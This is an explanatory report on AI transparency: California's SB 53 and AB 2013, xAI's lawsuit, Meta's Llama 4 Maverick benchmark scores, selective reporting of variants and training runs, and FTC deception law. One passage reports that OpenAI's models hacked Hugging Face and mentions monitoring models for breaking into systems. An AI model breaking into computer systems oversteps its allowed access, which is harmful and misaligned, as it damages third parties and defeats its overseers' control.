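Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some things out of their reports. The Seoul commitments excused signatories from disclosures that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to SB 53 while California's legislature was considering it in 2025. They argued that the bill endangered trade secrets, and that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the risk assessments companies would have to send to the state. They also considered a fine of up to $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error", and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for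 legislators, reproduces their letter.

The bill addresses these objections by letting a company black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. The business groups replied that it would be better not to require such information at all. But then outsiders could not tell whether a company had left something out because it was secret or because it was embarrassing.

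On security, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom thought that companies could safely publish general information about risks, but should disclose details of specific weaknesses with care, first warning those able to fix them. A company can report in a system card that a model gives real help with a dangerous pathogen without printing the instructions. Security is therefore a good reason to leave details out of a card, but a poor reason not to publish one.

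Legislators also reduced companies' legal exposure by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. As for cost, the most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The business groups objected to this threshold too, because a small company can also build a dangerous model. They have a point, but lowering the threshold would subject smaller firms to the costs the groups complained about.

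Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between how often people downloaded an openly available model and how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance. The thoroughness depended mostly on which company had made the model. This weakens another possible argument against a law, that customers will demand good reports if they value them.

The committee's analysis adds that uneven cards can mislead by creating the false impression that some models are inherently safer than others. A company that tests thoroughly and reports ten problems may look worse than one that hardly tests and reports none. The expert group also compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know more about their products' risks than anyone else does, but the comparison is not evidence that they are concealing anything similar.

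### Anthropic and OpenAI on compulsory disclosure

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025. It told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, and that without such a law companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 made this worry reasonable. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since a law based on its existing practices would require few changes from it and might require more from competitors that disclosed less.

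OpenAI lobbied against the legislation that year, although it is not among the opponents registered with the Assembly committee. In a public letter to Newsom, it warned against burdening small companies with rules meant for large ones: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. From January 2026, critics of a release could accuse the company of breaking the law as well as a promise, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

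On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California in a LinkedIn post to go further in law by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the request came a month after OpenAI's own models had hacked Hugging Face, so it may have been partly an attempt to reassure regulators and investors.

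Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, argued that the proposal could create a "moat" around OpenAI. New rules would require staff, technology and internal reviews that an established company can afford more easily than a start-up. OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, when it opposed the bill. It also says that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, which gives it a reason to want competitors to bear similar costs.

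But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary as models become more capable. If California kept the $500 million threshold, the rules would mainly affect OpenAI's largest competitors. The charge that they would hurt start-ups is weak unless the state extends them to smaller developers. In either case, the proposed monitoring and security rules might prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but they would not require OpenAI to publish more about how it tested a model, or make it easier for outsiders to check what it does publish.

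## What happens when published benchmark scores do not describe the released model?

In April 2025, Meta published an accurate benchmark score on the day it launched a model, but the score came from a version that the public could not get. Google, OpenAI and xAI drew criticism that year for a different problem, publishing reports late or not at all.

### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by *d* points should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their battles, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 53% for a lead of 20.

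On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's press release highlighted a score of 1417 on LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). This score put Maverick in second place, below Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Meta did disclose that the 1417 score came from a different version. In the launch text, which Willison quoted on his blog, Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version", and in the small print it said it had "optimized" this version "for conversationality". But even Willison, who follows AI closely, overlooked the disclosure. He told The Verge that the second-place ranking had really impressed him and said, "I'm kicking myself for not reading the small print."

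Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The experimental version fell from second place to fifth when scores were adjusted for length and formatting. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

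The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the gap, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of several benchmarks, and its *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranked the public version 15th of the 101 models the group tracked at the time.

### What Meta admitted and what it denied

Meta never disputed that it had tested one version and released another. A spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". LMArena's rules at the time did not explicitly forbid testing a different version from the one released.

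An anonymous post, apparently by a Meta employee who had resigned in protest, made a more serious accusation. It alleged that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into the model's post-training to produce presentable results, as quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said users had noticed uneven quality because services were still setting up the new models.

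In January 2026, the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This went further than Meta's own statement, which concerned one variant on one leaderboard. LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he was leaving to start his own AI company, and he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, but does not say who at Meta admitted it.

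LeCun's remark does not confirm the anonymous post's allegation about test questions, which remains unproven. A team that picks its best variant for each benchmark gets inflated scores even if it never trains on test questions.

### The 27 private variants

Meta had tested many more versions than the one it advertised. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million LMArena battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Because published data would not have revealed unreleased models, the researchers also scraped about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and recorded how the models answered questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard,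 the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

LMArena showed companies the results of these tests privately and let them withdraw any variant they did not want to release. To find out how much this helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

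The researchers also ran a simulation, but it is weaker evidence because they report in one place that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, and in another that testing 10 raises it by about 100.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena criticized the paper's simulation. It pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary, and that they had chosen this number arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in. LMArena added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider.

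LMArena was right about the simulation. It also objected that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but this hardly answers the researchers' point that chance alone can move a model up several places. LMArena disputed several of the researchers' figures, but not the 27 variants.

LMArena was defending its own product, and several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers could not see the final scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell how much of the 1417 score came from picking the best variant.

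### Why the best of many scores is too high

The effect of picking the best score is easiest to see when all the variants are equally good. If a company tests 27 variants that all deserve a score of exactly 1300, each measured score will still have a random error, with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points, because only a limited number of people vote on each variant. That figure is realistic because LMArena's margins for the identical Cohere copies were about ±20 points, or about two standard deviations if they were the usual 95% intervals.

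If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of *n* scores exceeds the true value by σ × c(n) on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and c(n) is the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | c(n) | Average excess of the best score, for σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
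| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

The company can therefore expect to publish a score of about 1320 for a model whose true score is 1300. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of 27 scores is too low only if all 27 are, which has a 1 in 2²⁷ chance, or about 1 in 134 million.

An extra 20 points would hardly matter to a user, since the model would win 53% of its battles against a previously equal model instead of 50%. But on a crowded leaderboard, 20 points can move a model up several places, and a company can put the higher rank in its press release.

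All 27 scores are accurate, since LMArena counted the votes correctly and the margin of error is right for any variant chosen in advance. But the company's claim is a half-truth, because readers of the press release will take 1320 for an ordinary score. If the company wrote "1320, the best of 27 variants", readers would know to expect something lower.

More votes can correct this kind of error, although the press release will still show the original score. If the winning variant had 2,000 votes when the company picked it and then receives 2,000 more, the excess in its combined score falls from about 20 points to about 10, and it keeps falling as more people vote.

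Variants can also differ in real quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, LMArena argues that these differences are not a problem, because benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best model. This is a good argument if the company releases the variant it picked. Meta released a different one, so more votes for the experimental version could not have made its score apply to the model people downloaded.

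LMArena initially replied to the study, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." That was not true of the experimental Maverick. Willison also complained that the reply ignored the main problem, which was that companies could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

### Leaked test questions

A model can also score too high because its training data included some of the test questions. For example, a model might be able to solve 60% of the kind of questions in a 100-question benchmark. If 20 of those 100 questions were in its training data and it memorised the answers, it will get those 20 right and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of about 68%. The company can truthfully report that score, but the model will solve only about 60% of a customer's new questions of the same kind.

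Researchers call it data contamination when a model's training data includes questions from a benchmark used to test it. This often happens by accident, because many benchmarks are on the web pages that developers collect. A company may not know that its training data contains a test, so a contaminated score isn't proof of dishonesty. But a company that checked, found the questions and published the score without comment would be misleading its readers.

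Developers can also raise a benchmark score without training on the actual test questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. To test the idea, Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to LMArena's own leaderboard, which is based on human votes. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one test with little general improvement.

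To avoid contamination, some benchmark makers keep their questions private, but then readers have to trust whoever has access to them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and advertised the model's results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, according to Branford and Kraft. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

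Branford and Kraft consider such behaviour incompatible with the whole idea of evaluation. That is too strong, because benchmarks cost money and a sponsor can pay for a fair one. They also present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, so the o3 score may have been sound. OpenAI's failure was not disclosing that it had funded the test and that only a spoken agreement kept the problems out of its training data. A reader who knew this might reasonably have given the result less weight until someone else had confirmed it. A written agreement would have cost almost nothing and been much easier to enforce.

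### Reporting one training run of many

Training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, affects things such as the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can therefore produce models of different quality.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) examined the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. Only three cards gave results from more than one run, and none reported how often training failed. Two disclosed that the released model was the best of three runs with different random seeds. The paper also describes experiments comprising 2,124 runs. In one setup, which trained a detector of made-up answers, the detector was usually about 97% accurate, but about one run in five fell below the required level, and several were hardly better than guessing.

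A card that reports only the 97% is accurate for anyone who downloads that model. It can mislead a hospital that uses the same setup to train a model on its own patients' records, because the hospital's training run may fail. Choi and colleagues propose that publishers report the number of runs, including discarded ones, and the number that failed. A publisher needs many runs to promise reliability. After three successes in three runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes 59 successes in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

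The same model can score differently depending on how the tester marks its answers. Soon after the Llama 4 release, the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". The overall score of Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 with no change to the model. Readers need such details to compare scores, but developers rarely give them. Reuel and colleagues compared results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, and found that the outsiders had disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none.

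### What followed

Meta lost some credibility. Willison called the score of 1417 "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it. When Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, a year later, Kahn reminded readers of the Llama 4 scores and treated the new scores as provisional until independent experts had tested them. The accusation about test questions came up again in July 2026, in Fortune's (2026) coverage of the Muse Spark 1.1 release.

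LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI unit. The scores were probably not the only reason for these changes, since many people found Llama 4 itself disappointing.

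LMArena changed its rules twice. Under its leaderboard policy from May 2025, the site marked a model's score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and kept the label until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). The rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), extend a similar label to any model that a company tested anonymously before release. A company that wants its model listed before the public can use it elsewhere must also confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

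These rules address the Maverick problem, and it would be much easier to prove that a written confirmation was false than that a press release was misleading. Arena did not adopt two other proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to ban withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Companies can still test many variants and see the results in private, although the fresh votes should remove most of the advantage from luck.

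No legal action over the scores seems to have followed, and Kahn mentions none in his account a year later. Meta's small print might not have protected it under the FTC's test. But Maverick was free to download, so a developer who chose it because of the published score of 1417 would have had trouble showing a court how much money they lost because the released model ranked 30 places lower.

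## What must developers say about training data, and can they refuse?

California and the European Union both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, whereas no law prescribed how Meta had to present its LMArena score. California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on January 1, 2026. xAI has sued to stop the state from enforcing it, and the outcome could affect what else American states can make AI companies disclose.

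### What the two summaries must contain

AB 2013 covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, including individuals and government agencies, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post the documentation on their own websites before releasing a system, even a free one. The law also covers systems released since January 1, 2022. Developers must post again when an update materially changes what a system can do or how well it works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law does not exempt small companies, but it does exempt systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government.

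The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). California lists 12 topics to cover but lets companies choose the layout.

| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the company's web crawlers; the most heavily scraped website domains |
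| Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | No direct equivalent |
| Amount and type | Number of data points, which can be a range; types of data | A size band for each medium, such as text or images; types of content |
| Dates | Period of collection, whether it continues, and when the developer first used the data | Latest date of collection, whether it continues, and the period of web crawling |
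| Copyright and licences | Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed it | Whether the company has commercial licences from rightsholders; how it respects their opt-outs |
| Personal data | Whether the data includes personal information or aggregate consumer information | Whether the company used data from users of its models or other services |
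| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Whether the company used it, and which models generated it |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why | Measures to remove illegal content |
| Base model | Not on the list | Name of any earlier general-purpose model that the company modified |

The EU template generally requires more names than California does. A company has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, although smaller firms can list fewer. A newspaper can therefore find out whether its website was among the most heavily scraped, but not which articles the company used. California requires more information about timing and personal information.

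Some of the answers are uninformative even when they are true. Most recent writing on the web is under copyright, and much of it mentions people by name. Any model trained on a large collection of web pages has therefore learned from both copyrighted material and personal information, so readers learn almost nothing from a "yes" on either point. The EU's size bands are also very wide. OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, which is the highest of three bands, so the real figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

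### What companies have posted

OpenAI's California posting covers its systems as a group. Popular AI reports that the posting dates the start of collection to around 2018 and names broad sources, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's posting also names broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, reports in its guide to the lawsuit, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), that Anthropic has posted a disclosure too.

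OpenAI's EU form for GPT-6 Astra is more useful than its California posting because it concerns a single model and names Common Crawl. A publisher can search Common Crawl's public index for its own pages. If they are there, OpenAI may have trained on them or filtered them out. The California posting groups several systems together, so the publisher can't tell which sources went into Astra and which went only into older systems. The grouping also makes the posting hard to refute, since "we use data from partnerships" is true if OpenAI used such data in any of the systems.

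Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of their drawings. xAI's posting under AB 2013 might show where to look and what years the data covers, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. To get one, the illustrator would probably have to sue and ask the court to order xAI to hand over its records.

Even a specific disclosure may not settle what a developer trained on. In a copyright lawsuit, Meta said it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt doesn't prove that the disclosure was incomplete. But the magazine publishers could challenge it in court, whereas readers of a public summary have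 no comparable way to question a developer.

### "Trained only on licensed data"

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "trained only on licensed data". AB 2013 requires it to post the sources or owners of its datasets and whether it bought or licensed them. If the posting lists "publicly available internet data", the mismatch with the advertisement is public. If the posting repeats the claim, the company has made a specific factual statement in a legally required document, which it would have difficulty calling puffery later.

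AB 2013 is less useful against a company that trained on text generated by an older model, which had learned from unlicensed pages. The company would have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but not which model had generated it. The EU template does require the name of that model, so a reader could look up the older model's own summary, if there is one. A dishonest company could also leave an unlicensed dataset out of its AB 2013 posting. The law gives the public no right to inspect the data, so the omission might only come to light through a leak or a lawsuit.

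AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. Popular AI notes that a California Assembly committee expected enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unfair business practice. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can get their money back but not damages. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

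The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If a court treated a missing or false posting as a single violation, the maximum would be $2,500, which is negligible for a large developer. If it counted a violation for each misled customer, the maximum for 10,000 customers would be $25 million. California does not appear to have sued anyone under AB 2013 yet, so no judge has had to decide how to count violations.

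### Why xAI says it can refuse

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published its posting the next day. In January it asked a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law until the case was over. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win. California argued that xAI had no right to sue because the state had not threatened it. But the state would not rule out an enforcement action, and Bernal let the case go ahead.

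One of xAI's claims concerns trade secrets. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that this protection can extend to trade secrets under a 1984 Supreme Court decision. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. In its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning the data, are trade secrets.

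To show why sources matter, xAI gave the example of developers who want to train a model on legal material. Many would think of the courts' own websites, but a developer who also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, might build a better model. If it had to name that source, its rivals could use it too. xAI added that it began building models in 2023, before the bill was introduced, and so had no reason to expect that it would have to publish such information.

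Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any. According to a detailed account of his order by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Describing a secret in a public document would destroy it, but courts allow parties to file such details confidentially, and xAI's own motion cited orders protecting training data in other lawsuits.

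This claim could still succeed if xAI identifies a real trade secret. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets companies redact them. California could remove much of the problem by adding a similar exception to AB 2013.

xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and this includes facts that a company would rather keep to itself. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech involved. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. Commercial speech, which roughly means information about a product or a transaction, usually gets intermediate scrutiny. The state then needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance that interest directly without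 going further than necessary.

xAI argued for strict scrutiny. It relied partly on a 2024 decision in favour of its sister company X, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that test to a law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content. Bernal thought that AB 2013 was probably different, because it gives customers information they can use to compare products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

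xAI also argued that the law would fail either test, because ordinary people learn nothing useful from a description of training data. It said customers care about how a model performs, which companies report in model cards. Bernal found that this strained credulity, and he was right. A business that fears copyright lawsuits has good reason to ask whether a model's training data was licensed. As for model cards, xAI published Grok 4's more than a month after the launch.

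But Bernal thought he did not have enough evidence to decide whether AB 2013 goes further than necessary. He wrote on March 4 that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not a likelihood, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). On appeal, xAI objected that he had refused the injunction on mere speculation that California might justify the law later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). This objection is serious because intermediate scrutiny requires the state to justify its law, so too little evidence should normally count against the state.

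xAI's remaining claim was that the law is too vague. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He also held that a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive.

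xAI's vagueness claim is hard to reconcile with its trade-secret claim. If 100 words are enough, xAI can probably comply without revealing anything valuable, and its existing posting may already be enough. Its secrets are at risk only if California requires something closer to 100 pages. The state's lawyers say the law requires only high-level descriptions. They could strengthen their position and help developers that are trying to comply by telling companies how much detail is enough.

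### The appeal and the climate ruling

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The question is hard for California because the law requires a summary "including, but not limited to" the 12 topics, which could let the state ask for more. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Meanwhile, Bernal has paused the rest of the case, but developers still have to post their summaries.

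The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports California. Its July brief, which it summarises in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 does not seem to burden xAI's speech unduly. CAIDP argues that removing certain material from the training data may be the best way to prevent a model from helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this if they know nothing about the data. That is true, but a high-level summary might not tell them either, since a developer could write that it "filtered harmful content" without mentioning pathogens.

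Nine days before the hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate disclosure laws in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. It allowed the state to require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, and a separate law on climate-related financial risks.

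The court treated disclosure of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because those emissions are facts about its operations that matter to investors, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains. Disclosure of third parties' emissions did not qualify because those emissions were too remote from the company's business. The law on financial risks failed because it required companies to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

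This reasoning mostly helps California against xAI. Where a developer got its data, when it collected it and whether it paid for it are facts about the developer's own conduct. xAI might reply that the copyright status of a scraped page is a fact about somebody else's work. But the developer has the page, whereas a company reporting its suppliers' emissions has to get the figures from them or estimate them. Explaining how the data serves the system's purpose, as the law requires, takes some judgement, but a developer can do it without taking a side in a political dispute.

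The evidence was better in the climate case, however. The court relied on studies which found that similar reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%, and nobody seems to have comparable figures for the benefits of training-data summaries. The court also rejected the claim that the emissions rules were needed to prevent misleading advertising, because California had not shown that companies which discuss climate change routinely mislead people. To defend AB 2013 as a protection against false claims about training data, California will probably need examples of such claims. The climate decision is also preliminary, and the business groups could ask a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review it.

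xAI's arguments could reach well beyond training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considered what they would mean for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require safety disclosures. Those laws may even be easier to attack after the climate ruling, because a company assessing catastrophic risks has to predict what people might do with its model. A list of data sources involves no such prediction. A state could reduce this danger by requiring companies to report the tests they ran and the results, which are facts about their own products, instead of their opinions about the future.

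### A training cost and an unnamed base model

Some disputed claims about training fall outside both summaries. For instance, neither has to include the cost of training, which is the subject of the best-known dispute about training.

In December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per hour for 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 to let the model handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The report stated that the cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

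The number of hours is plausible. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, so pre-training needed roughly:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Over 2.664 million chip-hours, this comes to about 340 trillion calculations per second per chip. An H800 can do nearly 1,000 trillion per second in a common number format, and large training runs often achieve about a third of their chips' maximum.

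Many readers nevertheless thought $5.6 million was the whole cost of building a rival to ChatGPT. Some applied the figure to R1, a later model that DeepSeek trained on top of V3. In late January 2025, amid alarm over how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built its models, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

DeepSeek's figure was accurate and the same report stated the main exclusions, so most of the blame belongs to the commentators who repeated the figure without mentioning them. DeepSeek shares some of the blame, because the summary at the top of its report gives the 2.788 million hours as the model's "full training". A specialist would understand this as all the stages of the final run, but an investor might not. Still, the exclusions were much easier to find than Meta's small print about Maverick, and they appeared in a technical paper instead of an advertisement.

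The other case concerns Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. In March 2026, its maker launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A user soon noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's internal name. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission "a miss", TechCrunch reported. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

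Cursor's customers might have been misled, though Moonshot was not, since it said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement. Customers who read about a company's new model and its training may well assume that the company built the model from scratch, which would make the announcement a half-truth. Whether the omission was material depends on the customer. A freelance programmer may care only about how well Composer 2 writes code, but a bank with a policy against Chinese models would certainly want to know that it was built on Kimi, even though Robinson's estimate shows that Cursor did a great deal of its own work on the model.

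AB 2013 might not have helped the bank. Cursor's maker probably counts as a developer under the law because it substantially modified a model, but the law's 12 topics don't include the base model's name. Bernal also left open whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from someone else and builds into its own product. The EU template, however, requires the base model's name. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for its own summary if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Robinson estimates that Cursor's maker used about three times the computing that went into the original, so it would probably have had to name Kimi if Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model.

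## Has any AI company been penalised for false claims about training or testing?

The rules on training data are new, but US law has long forbidden companies to deceive their customers, and agencies have used that law against AI companies that misdescribed their training or testing. The FTC settled with IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, and with Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text. The Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records. None of the three paid a penalty. Cruise, a driverless-car company that belonged to General Motors (GM), paid one for a false report to a federal regulator. No leading chatbot developer appears to have paid a penalty in the United States over a false statement in a system card, though several lawsuits against OpenAI are pending.

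### Deception and the duty to have evidence

To establish deception, the FTC only has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people on a material point, not that it actually deceived anyone. It judges an advertisement as a whole, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is accurate. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. But it is not liable for every far-fetched misreading. The agency noted in 1963 that the name "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark.

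A company must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before making it, as the FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement on advertising. Suppose a developer advertises that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but has never tested this. The advertisement is unlawful even if someone later measures the rate at 99.2%, although the FTC says that suing over a claim that proves true is often inappropriate. This duty makes cases much easier to bring, because the FTC can ask for the company's evidence and show that there isn't enough, without measuring the refusal rate itself.

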